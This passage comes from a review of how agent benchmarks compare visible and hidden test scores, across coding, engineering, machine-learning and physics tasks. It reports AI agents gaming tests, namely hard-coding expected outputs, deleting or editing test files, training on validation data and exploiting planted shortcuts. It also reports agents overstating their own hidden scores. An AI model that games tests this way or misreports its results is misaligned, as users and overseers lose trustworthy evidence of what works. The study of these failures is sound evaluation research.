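Another method was to show language models the problem and the finished code and ask them to classify the solution. On the puzzles with sound tests, the classifications from GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet always matched those of the human reviewers, and GPT-5 produced one false alarm. Gabor and colleagues conclude that the hidden tests added little to the models' classifications.

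That conclusion depends on which programs the reviewers saw. They examined 27 programs that a judge or another automatic check had marked as suspicious, plus a sample of the rest. The comparison included only 12 confirmed cases and probably missed any cheat that no method detected. Short contest programs are also easier to judge than large software projects, where other researchers have had less success with this method.

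The third check was for changes to the test files. It found one edit to the test script, by Gemini CLI. The other changes it found were all deletions of test files, in at least five trials, and the submitted program was correct in each of those trials.

Hidden tests give direct evidence of whether a program works, which is what a benchmark score is supposed to measure. Judges and file checks are used to detect cheating, and neither establishes this. Hidden tests can also save money by reducing the number of programs that a judge has to read.

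Hard-coding was much more common on nine puzzles with faulty tests. Codex did it on four, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. One puzzle asks for any pair of numbers with a certain property. For the input 1, the tests accept only the pair (20250126, 1), although any positive whole number would be valid as the first number. An agent can hardly pass without copying that answer. Hidden tests with the same fault do not help, because they also reject correct programs.

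### Harder tests or fitted programs

Zhao and colleagues argue that SpecBench's hidden tests introduce no new requirements, because the specification says that users will combine the features and the reference program passes both the visible and hidden tests. A program that fully meets the specification should have no gap between its visible and hidden test scores, so they conclude that any positive gap comes from gaming the visible tests.

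A gap between visible and hidden test scores shows that a program falls short of the specification, but not necessarily that it was fitted to the visible tests. Combining features may be harder than building them one at a time. If a program handles each feature correctly 97% of the time, independently of the others, it will pass about 97% of tests that use one feature, 86% of tests that use five and 74% of tests that use ten. When the visible tests use one feature each and the hidden tests use five or ten, the gap is 11 or 23 points without any fitting. Larger programs have more features to combine, so this difficulty alone could explain some of the gap's growth with program size.

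In one SpecBench case study, fitting to the visible tests can't explain the gap between visible and hidden test scores. Claude's C Compiler is a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its development used a standard suite of over 900 C programs and did not use SpecBench. On SpecBench's compiler task, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points.

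Nearly all of the difference came from tests that check whether a compiler rejects invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. Zhao and colleagues still call this reward hacking because the standard suite contained only valid programs and the compiler was optimised for that suite. But the suite didn't cover invalid programs, and the compiler would have had the same flaw even if nobody had tried to raise a score.

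Compilers that agents built for this task under AIDE had a median gap of 55 points. The difference between the two sets of tests might therefore explain about a quarter of a typical gap on this task. It might explain more, because half of the hidden tests came from the suite that Claude's C Compiler already passed. Some of the agents' compilers had no gap because they didn't work and failed both sets, so a small gap is a good sign only when the hidden score is high.

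Zhao and colleagues also tested what happens when the visible tests include combinations of features. If agents neglect combinations only because the visible tests don't reward them, the gap should shrink. On the SQL database task, it fell from 35 points to 9, a difference of about one of that task's 11 hidden tests. On the compiler task it grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed. The researchers suggest that some combinations are "genuinely difficult to implement", so gaming probably doesn't explain every gap.

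Their earlier GPU study has a similar problem. It counted an attempt as reward hacking if the code ran faster in isolation but did not speed up the training of a whole model. If an operation takes 2% of the training time, doubling its speed saves only 1% of the total, which could easily disappear in measurement noise. Some of the 74% of attempts labelled as reward hacking may have been real improvements to operations that take up little of the training time.

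### Crashes and the written requirement

AgentSWE's scores on hidden cases are low partly because many of the delivered agents failed to work. Of 270 Creation executions on these cases, 157 (58%) scored zero for failing the basic conditions, and 139 of those ended with an error. Some agents crashed within a second because they couldn't read the input or tried to install software in a folder where the requirement forbade it. Others ran for a while, rejected their own output and reported the failure.

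Executions that broke down explain only part of the low scores. The 113 executions that produced something to grade averaged about 27 out of 100. In the longer runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a third of the hidden executions produced no valid result. Excluding these would raise the hidden average from 32 to about 47, still 23 points below the average visible score.

A crash can result from overfitting. The database agent with two hard-coded examples stopped with an error because it didn't recognise the hidden requests. An agent that crashes on every input, however, also fails the provided cases, so there is no gap between its visible and hidden scores. Distinguishing the two kinds of crash requires finding out why each agent crashed.

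Wang and colleagues answer the complaint that the hidden cases are unfairly hard by noting that the requirement "states what the held-out cases test". The coding agent could read every demand in advance, including those that the two examples left out. This is a good reason to use the hidden score to measure whether the agent did the job. A customer who asked for a translator that handles several languages would not accept one that handles only the language in the examples.

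The coding agents may have understood the whole requirement and been unable to meet it, rather than fitting their work to the examples. In eight of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ten Editing runs, the model received feedback during development about a specific violation that was still present on the hidden cases. Of the 33 Editing runs that delivered anything, 28 left a requested feature missing, unused or only partly working, and 13 showed signs of fitting to the visible cases. Some runs had both problems.

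### What the code can add

Passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not enough to show reward hacking, as Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) state in *Countdown-Code*, a study of how models learn to cheat on tests. They used a language model to check the code for copied test values or fixed return values. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 75% to 97% of solutions, depending on the model that wrote them and the set of exercises.

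Two of their examples would be indistinguishable in a benchmark that recorded only scores. One exercise was to find the largest number smaller than n that divides n evenly. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, and a model submitted a program that always returns 1. According to a comment in the code, this replaced the real implementation to make the test pass.

In the other exercise, a program had to rearrange and reduce a list of numbers so that the list started at 1 and no number exceeded its neighbour by more than 1. The model's program used a sensible general method but did not set the first number to 1. Every visible list already contained a 1, so the program passed the visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues count the program from the first exercise as reward hacking and this one as an ordinary bug.

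*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists similar signs for larger software projects, including code that behaves differently when it recognises a sample input, an expected string or the name of a test file. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) also bases its judgement on the submitted code and excludes heuristic solutions with no evidence of being written for the tests. Under definitions like these, most of the SQL databases that failed on combined queries would not count as reward hacking, although their visible scores were just as misleading.

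An undeserved pass may result from a weak verifier rather than deliberate cheating. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to add seven tests to an existing file. It broke the instructions by writing all seven in a new file, and the verifier accepted them, but there was no evidence that the agent had exploited the weak check on purpose.

Cheating can also increase with difficulty, so evidence that a task is hard doesn't rule out cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) measured cheating directly by planting shortcuts, such as a hidden copy of the solution, in games including Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi. Most of the five models cheated more often as the games got harder. SpecBench's larger tasks may therefore lead to both more honest failures and more attempts to get around the tests. Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less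 on EvilGenie as they improved, but Gabor and colleagues suggest that the newer models solve more of the puzzles honestly and may still cheat on problems harder than any in the benchmark.

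## Visible and hidden scores compared on engineering and machine-learning tasks

The SpecBench and AgentSWE results don't show how much of the gap between visible and hidden scores comes from programs fitted to the supplied examples and how much from harder hidden tests. OWE-Bench makes this easier to examine because its engineering tasks differ in how the hidden cases relate to the provided ones, and Cole and colleagues report the gap for each task. Studies of machine-learning contests help separate two other possible causes, which are that agents overfit their data and that they measure their own progress badly.

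### How OWE-Bench scores a submission twice

Engineers and scientists wrote the 26 tasks: eight in software, five in physical engineering, six in machine learning and seven in scientific computing. Fourteen models made eight attempts at each task, 2,912 in total, with a limit of 4 to 18 hours per attempt. Scores measure how much of the possible improvement the agent delivered, with no pass mark. A solution no better than the starting one scores 0%, and one that matches an estimate of what current technology can achieve scores 100%. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averages 54.6%.

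On 21 tasks, the researchers ran each frozen submission on both the provided and the hidden cases and scored both with the same formula. They could not do this for the other five. Four of those ask for a forecast of the hidden cases, so there is nothing to run on the provided ones, and the fifth would have needed too much GPU time.

Submissions scored 18 points higher on the visible cases than on the hidden ones, with a 95% interval of 16.0 to 19.3. The three strongest models averaged 48 on the hidden cases, but would have averaged 64 if only the visible cases had been checked.

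Deliberate cheating explains very little of this. Language models reviewed every trial, and people checked the suspicious ones. They found exploit attempts in 38 trials (1.3%). Most of these attempts earned nothing, and the researchers set the scores of the other eight to zero.

### Where the 18 points come from

| How the provided cases relate to the hidden ones | Tasks | Average gap | Range across tasks |
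|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn in the same way | 9 | 11 points | 0 to 54 |
| Supplied with their answers | 4 | 21 points | 10 to 35 |
| Different in kind by design | 8 | 24 points | −3 to 70 |

Two tasks account for most of the last row. In the vibration task, every submission scored 100% on the provided recordings, but the average on the hidden recordings, which come from new machines, was 33%. In the other task, which is to fill in the parts of satellite images covered by clouds, submissions averaged 94% on the provided data and 24% on the hidden data, which tests whether the method works in new regions.

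Cole and colleagues say the gaps on these two tasks are expected and are not overfitting. Without these tasks, the average gap over the other 19 is 12 points, and the figure in the table's last row falls from 24 to 9. The low hidden scores still matter because both tasks require a method that transfers. Checking only the visible data would have given near-perfect scores to methods that mostly did not transfer.

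On five of the nine tasks whose cases were drawn in the same way, the gap was at most about 3 points, similar to the gaps on Kaggle. These tasks include training a model on chess puzzles, simulating seismic waves and designing concrete buildings. The average gap of 11 points comes mainly from two software tasks, MicroPython (25 points) and one that asks for the shortest SQL script that reproduces a series of database changes (54 points). The average gap on the other seven is about 2 points.

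Software scores can drop to zero on hidden cases because a program's speed or size counts only if its results are correct. Of 896 attempts at software tasks, 134 passed every check on the provided cases but scored zero on the hidden ones. In the SQL task, Claude Opus 5.5 tested its rules for shortening scripts only on patterns those rules already handled, never on larger, unfamiliar workloads.

A breakdown by domain is less informative than it looks, because one task can dominate a small group.

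| Domain | Tasks scored twice | Average gap | Average without the task with the largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical engineering | 5 | 13 points | 11 points |
| Machine learning | 5 | 15 points | 2 points |
| Scientific computing | 3 | 22 points | −1 point |
| Software engineering | 8 | 20 points | 15 points |

Scientific computing has the largest average only because of the satellite task. The gaps in software and physical engineering are spread over more tasks.

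### A program that rebuilt only the example parts

In one physical engineering task, the agent has 16 hours to write a program that turns drawings of machined parts into editable 3D models. The drawings show each part from several sides but don't include dimensions. The provided cases include both the drawings and the correct parts, and the verifier runs the finished program on drawings of other parts.

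Cole and colleagues illustrate the gap with the best of Gemini 4 Argon's eight attempts. The program rebuilt two example parts, a flange and a bracket, perfectly and scored 1.00 on each. It then received drawings of a different flange and bracket, which had details that the examples lacked. It made the flange's outline too large and cut back its top edge, scoring 0.14. The new bracket had a leaning upright, but the program produced a short, straight block and scored 0.00.

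This example is extreme, since the average gap on this task across all models was 19 points. Still, Argon ranked first of the fourteen models on the provided parts, both in this task and in a similar one that starts from 3D scans, but only seventh and eighth on the hidden parts.

In 14 of Argon's 16 submissions to these two tasks, the program checked its work by comparing the part it had built with the drawing or scan. This check needs no answer key, so it can also run on hidden parts. To measure how much such checks help, the researchers disabled them in 16 programs by GPT-6.1 Sol. Scores fell by 26 points on hidden parts and by 47 on provided ones, so the checks helped on both but more on the provided parts. Disabling them also reduced the gap between provided and hidden scores on the drawing task from 45 points to 14, even though it made the programs worse.

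### Inflated scores in mostly the right order

The fourteen models rank in nearly the same order by visible score as by hidden score. The rank correlation is 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on both scores.

Argon is the main exception. Its gap is 35 points, compared with 10 to 22 for the other models, and a visible-only check would have moved it from eighth place to fifth. Argon rose in 98.5% of random resamples of the tasks, but by three or more places in only 65%. Most of the rise comes from the three tasks that involve 3D models. Without them, Argon would move up only one place, but its gap would still be the largest, at 30 points.

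The correlation is high in large part because the models differ so widely. Average scores on the full benchmark range from 1% to 55%, and an error of ten points can't reverse the order of two models that are thirty points apart, though it can easily reverse two with similar scores. The three models ranked next after Fable 5.2 are within a point of each other on the hidden cases, and their order changes on the visible ones. Averaging over 21 tasks also raises the correlation. On single tasks it ranges from 1.00 for the chess puzzles to about 0.5 for MicroPython and the SQL scripts, so a benchmark with only a few tasks like those last two could rank models quite wrongly.

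### Choosing the best of eight attempts

A visible score can also help a developer decide which of several attempts to use. On the 21 tasks, an attempt picked at random from a model's eight averaged 25.8 on the hidden cases. The attempt with the best visible score averaged 32.2, and the attempt with the best hidden score averaged 38.0. Choosing by visible score gained 6.4 points over a random pick, about half of the 12.2 points that choosing by hidden score would have gained.

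The true share is probably somewhat higher, because picking the attempt with the best hidden score in hindsight also selects for luck. Cole and colleagues tested this on 16 new concrete buildings, where the attempts chosen by visible score scored about 3 points higher than the attempts that had done best on the original hidden buildings.

Visible scores were least useful for choosing among submissions on the tasks where they were most inflated. Choosing by visible score captured nearly all of the possible gain on the chess and seismic tasks, but only 7% on the SQL task and none on the vibration task, where every submission had the same perfect score. Across the 21 tasks, the gap between visible and hidden scores had a correlation of −0.81 with the share of the possible gain captured. For Argon, choosing by visible score was no better than choosing at random on the 3D-model tasks, and on three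 software tasks the program chosen this way scored zero on the hidden cases.

Making more attempts also did not make up for shortening them. On five tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol made either one full-length attempt or two half-length attempts, of which the one with the better visible score was kept. Halving the time lowered the score by 9.7 points, and choosing the better of two attempts recovered 4.0 of them.

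### What agents expected of their own work

An agent that could detect that its visible score was inflated could warn its user. To test whether agents can do this, the researchers gave each run's log and instructions to the model that had done the run and asked it to predict both scores. All fourteen models overestimated their hidden scores, by 21 points on average (95% interval 18 to 25). The models also gave a range for each prediction that was meant to contain the hidden score 80% of the time. The ranges contained it in 55% of runs, and nearly all the misses were too optimistic.

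The models predicted a gap of only 5.5 points between visible and hidden scores. On 14 tasks where their predicted visible scores were accurate to within 5 points, they predicted a gap of 7 points and the real gap was 20, so misjudging the visible score can't explain the error. They predicted a larger gap on the vibration and satellite tasks, but still predicted hidden scores of 75 to 82, when the real ones were 24 and 33.

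The models made these predictions from the log after each run, so they may differ from what an agent would have reported when it submitted. But the agents' own estimates of their scores, recorded in 89% of runs, were also too high, by 25 points on average. In about half the runs the agent mentioned a risk that its work would not generalise, yet the predictions for those runs were just as inflated. Telling agents to validate their changes more carefully did not raise their hidden scores.

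The researchers had decided in advance that their claim that agents can't foresee the gap would pass if agents expected less than half of the gap where it is largest. Agents expected 27% of the gap where the hidden cases differed by design, which met the criterion, but 55% where the provided cases came with answers, which narrowly failed it.

### Comparing agents with reference designs

To check whether the hidden cases were simply harder, Cole and colleagues also scored the best-known design for each building in both sets of the concrete-building task. The gap between visible and hidden scores was 10.7 points larger for six models' submissions than for these reference designs (95% interval 1.9 to 18.7). About half of the excess was related to building size, which counts for more in the hidden set. The remaining 5 points or so might come from fitting the provided buildings.

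The raw gap on this task, averaged over all fourteen models, was only 3 points. A raw gap can therefore be small despite some overfitting if good designs score better on the hidden cases. The researchers report such a comparison only for this task, so it is unknown how much of the overall 18 points comes from overfitting.

The researchers' selection of tasks may also have enlarged the average gap. They rejected a task if a leading model got two-thirds of the way to the maximum score over three attempts. Tasks with low hidden scores passed this filter even when their visible scores were high, so the final 26 may have larger gaps than ordinary engineering work.

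### Validation scores in machine-learning contests

MLE-bench tests agents on past Kaggle contests. An agent receives labelled training data and must predict the labels of a test set. It gets no test scores while it works, so it usually sets aside some of the labelled data as a validation set and submits the model that scores highest on it.

In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) compared the submission with the best validation score to the one that scored best on the test. They ran the model GLM 5.2 on 29 contests for 24 hours each and expressed results as percentiles, the share of human entries that a submission beats. The difference was 1.9 percentile points when the agent worked in one long session, and 6.8 when a program started many independent sessions and chose among their results.

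This is smaller than a visible–hidden gap because both submissions get a test score. It corresponds to the 5.8-point difference in OWE-Bench between the attempt with the best visible score and the attempt with the best hidden score, and some of it is due to unavoidable luck.

Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that independent sessions lose more because each one divides the data differently, so their validation scores aren't comparable. In 12-hour runs, starting every session from a shared validation set cut the loss from 5.4 points to 2.0. But the sessions also produced weaker submissions, and the final choice was no better than before. The researchers consider these results too uncertain for strong conclusions.

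Inconsistent measurement may also explain a more worrying result, that agents do worse when they search for longer. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) reproduced this decline with agents that chose their own validation data and reported their own scores. The researchers then fixed the data split in advance. The agents trained on 80% of the labelled data and received scores on another 10% whose labels they couldn't see. The last 10%, which the agents never used, was used to choose the final submission.

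With this arrangement, the average percentile rose from 71.8 after 24 hours to 76.0 after 72 hours, while without it the average stayed at about 56. Choosing the final submission by the scores that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it with the untouched data, which would be hard to explain if the agents had overfitted to those scores. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noise, such as lucky divisions of the data and faulty scoring code, rather than from memorised data.

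That conclusion covers agents that see scores but not answers, as Kaggle contestants do. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested both situations with Claude Opus on tasks such as image classification and language modelling. On all eight datasets, agents that received only validation scores did about as well on holdout data as on the validation data, even after several hundred iterations. Agents did just as well when told only whether each new model beat the previous best, a stricter form of Blum and Hardt's Ladder.

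The researchers then gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise validation performance above all else. Of 102 models recorded during these runs, 38 scored over 10% better on the validation data than on the holdout. Many agents had trained on the validation examples. Some tasks also had smaller validation sets or incorrect labels, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from access alone. But a benchmark that checks solutions only on the supplied data also gives agents access to the examples used for scoring, and rewards high scores on them.

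Bertran and colleagues also detected the overfitted models without using the holdout. They summarised each agent's method in at most 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) and gave the summary to a new agent that had the training data but not the validation data. A summary that short can convey a good method, but not the details of thousands of validation examples. If the new agent could not match the original validation score, they treated the original model as suspect. This test flagged all 38 overfitted models and six of the other 64.

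*MLS-Bench* (2026) has agents try to improve machine-learning methods. It reports that for most models the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar settings shrank from the first submission to the last, so longer work doesn't always widen the gap.

*AgentGA* (2026) reports four long runs on Kaggle contests. The score that guided the search rose in all four. The Kaggle score generally rose with it in the two best-ranked runs, but the two scores did not match well in the two worst-ranked runs. The data may partly explain the mismatch. In one of those contests, 51% of the rows in a random holdout had an exact duplicate in the training data, so a model could score well on the holdout by memorizing rows.

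### Shortcuts planted in the data

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted flaws of this kind in three artificial prediction tasks. Each task has a shortcut that works on the public test set but not on a held-out set that the agent never sees. The agents could read the public test answers, but the instructions allowed only the scoring program to use them.

In one task, each row of data comes from a source such as a user or a device, and the number to predict is

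y = β·x + b + noise

where x is the row's 50 measurements, β is a fixed set of weights, and b is an offset particular to the source. The measurements explain 40% of the variation in y, the offset another 40%, and noise the rest. An honest method can learn β but can't predict b for a new source, so it leaves at least 60% of the variation unexplained. But every source in the public test set also has four rows in the training data. Averaging their answers recovers most of the offset and leaves only about 25% unexplained. In the held-out set all the sources are new, and the averages are useless.

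In another task, each public test row has four near-duplicates in the training data with exactly the same answer, so a program can copy that answer. In the remaining task, the labels are coin flips, so no method has an expected accuracy above 50% on new data.

A small test set is easier to exploit, as with Blum and Hardt's lists of random guesses. The smallest version of the coin-flip task has 20 public test rows. If an agent tries 100 unrelated classifiers that guess at random, there is an 88% chance that at least one gets 15 or more rows right, an accuracy of at least 75%. On the largest version, which has 20,000 test rows, the best of 100 would typically score only about one percentage point above 50%.

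Seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each attempted 180 runs. Two language models judged whether each submission was reward hacking, and 57% of their verdicts were yes. The rate was 83% for the task with shared sources, 73% for the near-duplicates and 16% for the coin flips. Instructions that warned against such shortcuts lowered the overall rate by only 6 percentage points.

| Task type and verdict | Verdicts | Median public-to-held-out gap | Share worse on held-out data |
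|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips, hacking | 135 | 25 points of accuracy | 96% |
| Coin flips, not hacking | 689 | 0.5 points of accuracy | 69% |
| Numerical prediction, hacking | 1,076 | 1.005 in prediction error | 100% |
| Numerical prediction, not hacking | 340 | 0.012 in prediction error | 72% |

The difference between the verdicts is large, but Prasad and colleagues caution that it does not independently confirm them, because the judges saw the held-out scores. The judges were also instructed to count a submission as hacking if it showed the gap expected from the planted shortcut. A large gap could therefore have led the judges to the verdict it appears to support in the table.

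The gap between public and held-out scores is stronger evidence than the verdicts. The researchers built the data, so they know that the held-out set differs from the public one mainly in lacking the shortcut. A large gap therefore nearly always means that the submission relied on the shortcut or on chance patterns in the public labels, whereas the hidden cases in OWE-Bench can be harder for many reasons.

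It doesn't show that the agent meant to cheat. A common method called nearest neighbours predicts each answer from the most similar training rows, so it would exploit the near-duplicates automatically. An agent that tried several standard methods and kept the best would probably end up with it. But another language model read what the agents had written in the 681 runs that both judges called hacking, and in 59% of them it found that the agent had identified the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid.

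## Scientific data analysis: one supplied dataset or many hidden ones

Prasad and colleagues could tell when a method relied on a planted shortcut because they had generated the data and knew the right answers. A scientist analysing a real experiment usually can't do this, because there is often only one dataset and the closest thing to a right answer is a value other scientists have published.

A benchmark can turn such a dataset into a task by giving the data to an agent and comparing the agent's result with the published value. A match is weak evidence that the agent's method is correct, because a wrong method can give the right number on one dataset. The agent may remember the value from its training data or look it up. It may also keep adjusting its analysis until the result looks right, or make two errors that cancel out in this dataset.

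### Sealed worlds in particle physics

Particle physicists have long used two checks that address these problems. In a blind analysis, they fix the method before they look at the part of the data that contains the result, so they can't steer the result towards the value they expect. In an injection test, they add an artificial signal of known size to the data and see whether the analysis recovers it.

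Novák, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HEP-Ex-Bench*, apply both checks to agents. Their benchmark has four tasks based on real analyses at CMS, one of the detectors at the Large Hadron Collider. Two tasks ask for properties of the Higgs boson (its mass and its width, each along with how often it is produced), and the other two ask for corrections to the detector's measurements. Each task runs as follows:

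1. The agent receives instructions, a simulated dataset called the public world, and further simulations of how the detector behaves at its standard settings. It can search the web for published methods and has up to 7.5 hours.
2. The agent delivers a pipeline, meaning a program that goes from the recorded collisions to a final result with an uncertainty. The evaluator freezes it.
3. The evaluator reruns the pipeline offline on 10 to 40 sealed worlds, depending on the task. These are simulated datasets that the agent has never seen. The true values differ between them, and so does the detector's behaviour, for which there are 13 possible settings. Some contain no Higgs signal at all.
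4. The evaluator compares each result with the hidden truth and with the result of an expert's reference analysis of the same world.

Knowing the published Higgs mass of about 125 GeV (a unit physicists use for both energy and mass) does not help an agent in a world where the mass is 115 GeV. The sealed worlds also test whether a pipeline was tuned to the public world, because such tuning would bias its results towards that world's values.

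Few evaluations run submitted code on data it was not developed on. Novák and colleagues compare their benchmark with eight earlier benchmarks, analysis agents and data challenges, and only two of the eight do so.

### Scoring a value together with its uncertainty

For each sealed world, the pipeline reports a value x and an uncertainty σ. If the true value is t and the reference analysis has uncertainty σ_ref, the penalty is

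Δ = ln(σ/σ_ref) + ½(z² − 1), where z = (x − t)/σ

The logarithm penalises an analysis that is less precise than the reference. The other term depends on the pull, z, which is the error divided by the analysis's own uncertainty. If the uncertainties are accurate, z² averages 1 and this term averages zero. For an analysis as precise as the reference, the penalty is 0 for a pull of 1, 1.5 for a pull of 2 and 4 for a pull of 3.

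Suppose a pipeline always reports 125 GeV with an uncertainty of 0.12 GeV, roughly the precision of CMS's measurement in this channel, and the reference analysis is equally precise.

| Reported mass | True mass | Pull (z) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 ± 0.12 GeV | 125 GeV | 0 | −0.5 |
| 125 ± 0.12 GeV | 115 GeV | 83 | about 3,472 |
| 125 ± 10 GeV | 115 GeV | 1 | 4.4 |

The memorised answer beats a sound analysis, whose penalty averages zero, if the true mass is 125 GeV, but it does very badly if the true mass is 115 GeV. Claiming a larger uncertainty, σ, reduces the penalty for a 10 GeV error only until σ reaches 10 GeV, where the penalty is still 4.4.

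The evaluator averages the penalties over all the worlds and adds a term for errors that the worlds share. If every result is too high by the same fraction b of its uncertainty, the expected penalty is b²/2 from the individual worlds plus another b²/2 from the shared term. The measurement score is e^(−2Δ), where Δ is the resulting penalty, so a penalty of zero gives 100% and a penalty of 4.4 gives about 0.01%. A score of 50% means the analysis is as good as the reference would be with half the data. Smaller penalties apply to faults such as a statistical model that doesn't fit the data.

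To find out how many worlds this requires, Novák and colleagues simulated seven kinds of flawed analysis, including overconfident, biased and memorised ones. With one sealed world, a flawed analysis beat the reference up to 35% of the time. The rate fell to about 3% or less with ten worlds and to under 0.5% with twenty.

### Submissions with deliberate flaws

Novák and colleagues also tested the scoring on the real tasks, by taking the reference analysis and introducing one fault at a time. These are the results for the Higgs mass task:

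| Deliberate fault | Score relative to the reference |
|---|---|
| Overstates its uncertainties threefold | 88% |
| Ignores part of the data | 76% |
| Understates its uncertainties | 34% |
| Skips the calibration of electrons and muons | 4% |
| Crashes on more than half of the worlds | 1% |
| Reports a memorised value | under 1% |
| Reports a constant | under 1% |

The missing calibration is the most relevant fault. The Higgs boson in this task decays into electrons and muons, so an error in measuring their momentum becomes an error in the mass. In the public world, the detector behaves exactly as in the standard simulation, so there is nothing to correct. A pipeline without calibration would probably give the right mass there, and a check on that world alone would accept it. Testing on the sealed worlds reduces its score to 4%.

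The 88% score for overstated uncertainties looks too high. By the formula above, an analysis whose uncertainties were actually three times too large would score about 27%. This is probably because the evaluator recomputes the mass and uncertainty from the submitted statistical model rather than taking them from the agent's report, so a misstatement in the report alone lowers the score less.

On the task of calibrating electrons and muons, a submission with partly fabricated data still scored 69%. It had relabelled as passing a fifth of the particles that failed an identification test. Only the corrections that depend on those labels were badly wrong, and the others kept the average up. The scores for individual corrections showed where the problem was.

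### How the agents did

Novák and colleagues tested eleven models, giving each nine sessions per task. Averaged over the four tasks, Gemini 4 Argon reached 60% of the expert reference, GPT-6 Astra 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 31%. No open-weight model exceeded 10%. Argon also had by far the largest gap between visible and hidden results on OWE-Bench, so a large gap doesn't rule out good results on hidden data.

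Results varied widely between sessions. On the Higgs mass task, Opus 5.5 averaged 49%, but its best session reached 89%. Extra help in the instructions made little difference. The shortest version only named the quantities to measure, while the longest warned that the detector might behave differently from the simulation and set out an expert's plan. The five leading models did no better on any task with the full plan than with a version that gave only the physics background and the warning. The agents apparently struggled more with carrying out the analysis than with knowing what it required.

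The agents were also overconfident. Their uncertainties were often as small as the expert's, but their results were further from the true values than those uncertainties implied. On the Higgs mass task, poor submissions often also failed a goodness-of-fit test. This test checks whether the statistical model describes the data, so it doesn't require the true value. An evaluator can therefore catch some bad analyses with the supplied data alone by testing more than the final number.

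These scores compare agents with an expert on the sealed worlds, not with the agents' own results on the public one, so they don't measure a visible–hidden gap. A low score could come from a pipeline that fits the public world too closely or from one that was poor everywhere.

Sealed worlds can also be too much alike. Six of Argon's sessions beat the expert at calibrating jets (sprays of particles). Their corrections to the energy scale were about as accurate as the expert's, with uncertainties about half as large. But the expert's uncertainties allow for differences between real collisions and the simulation's model of them, and all the sealed worlds share much of that model. The smaller uncertainties were right for these worlds but could be too small for real data. Novák and colleagues suggest adding worlds from other simulation programs.

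### Formulas that fit only inside the range of the data

In equation discovery, the agent receives a table of measurements and must find the formula behind them. Formulas that fit the table equally well may give different results for inputs outside it.

*LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is one of the standard benchmarks. Its 239 tasks are meant to prevent models from reciting textbook equations. For 111 of them, the researchers solved a known physics equation for a different variable. The other tasks combine familiar terms with invented ones. A chemical reaction rate, for example, might include the usual −kA, where A is a concentration, and an invented term such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴).

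That last term shows how a formula can fit the data and still be wrong. Let k = 1 and β = 0.01, and suppose the measurements cover concentrations from 0 to 1. The denominator then never exceeds 1.01, so the simpler formula A² is at most 1% too high. At a concentration of 5, the denominator is 7.25, so A² is more than seven times the correct value. Even many new measurements between 0 and 1 would hardly distinguish the formulas.

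The tasks with invented terms therefore have three sets of data. *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (2026) describes them as 4,000 points for finding the formula, 500 test points from the same range and 500 from beyond it. The 111 rearranged equations have no test points beyond the range, so nearly half of the benchmark doesn't test whether a formula extrapolates. Shojaee and colleagues also have a language model compare each formula with the true equation, which they can do only because they know that equation.

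*STRIDE* (Su, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested several discovery systems on the five hardest tasks in each of four fields. The table shows results for two existing systems, both using the language model GPT-5.1. The error is the average squared error divided by the variance of the true values, so always answering with their average would score 1.

| Field | LLM-SR, same range | LLM-SR, beyond it | SR-Scientist, same range | SR-Scientist, beyond it |
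|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactions | 0.00007 | 0.42 | 0.00008 | 3.6 |
| Oscillators | 0.0008 | 743 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| Materials | 0.0009 | 0.11 | 0.002 | 0.21 |
| Population growth | 0.00004 | 6.9 | 0.0003 | 0.90 |

Inside the range, LLM-SR has the smaller error in all four fields. Beyond it, SR-Scientist has the smaller error in two of them, and LLM-SR's error for oscillators is more than 50,000 times SR-Scientist's. Anyone who tested only on points inside the range would have chosen the worse system for predicting oscillators beyond it.

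The figure of 743 needs careful interpretation, though, because 65% of LLM-SR's predictions for oscillators beyond the range were still within 10% of the truth, compared with 75% inside it. A few enormous errors must therefore dominate the average. For materials, all its predictions beyond the range were within 10%, even though the error measure had risen more than a hundredfold. The measure probably rose because the true values vary less there, which makes the same error count for more.

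Older methods have the same weakness. PySR, a search program that uses no language model, was tested on a simulated oscillator. Within the range of the data it was fitted to, 98% of its predictions were within 10% of the true values, but outside that range only 29% were. On the same problem, Su and colleagues' own system, STRIDE, predicted every point to within 0.1%, both inside and outside the range.

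STRIDE's error inside the range was also far smaller than PySR's, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ compared with 5 × 10⁻⁵. An error that small suggests that STRIDE found the exact law, so data from one range can sometimes identify the right formula. This depends on the simulated data being nearly noise-free, because with ordinary measurement noise both formulas could fit about equally well.

Scores aren't always lower outside the range of the supplied data. *Coupled Harness–Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.1% inside the range and 85.3% beyond it on the same benchmark, a negative distribution gap. The measure counts a task as solved only if the relative error is small at every test point. If a true value is 0.0005, missing it by 0.0001 is a 20% error, and such tiny values were less common beyond the range. With 5% of the points excluded, accuracy was slightly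 lower beyond the range (95.4%) than inside it (96.1%).

### Keeping the test answers out of the workspace

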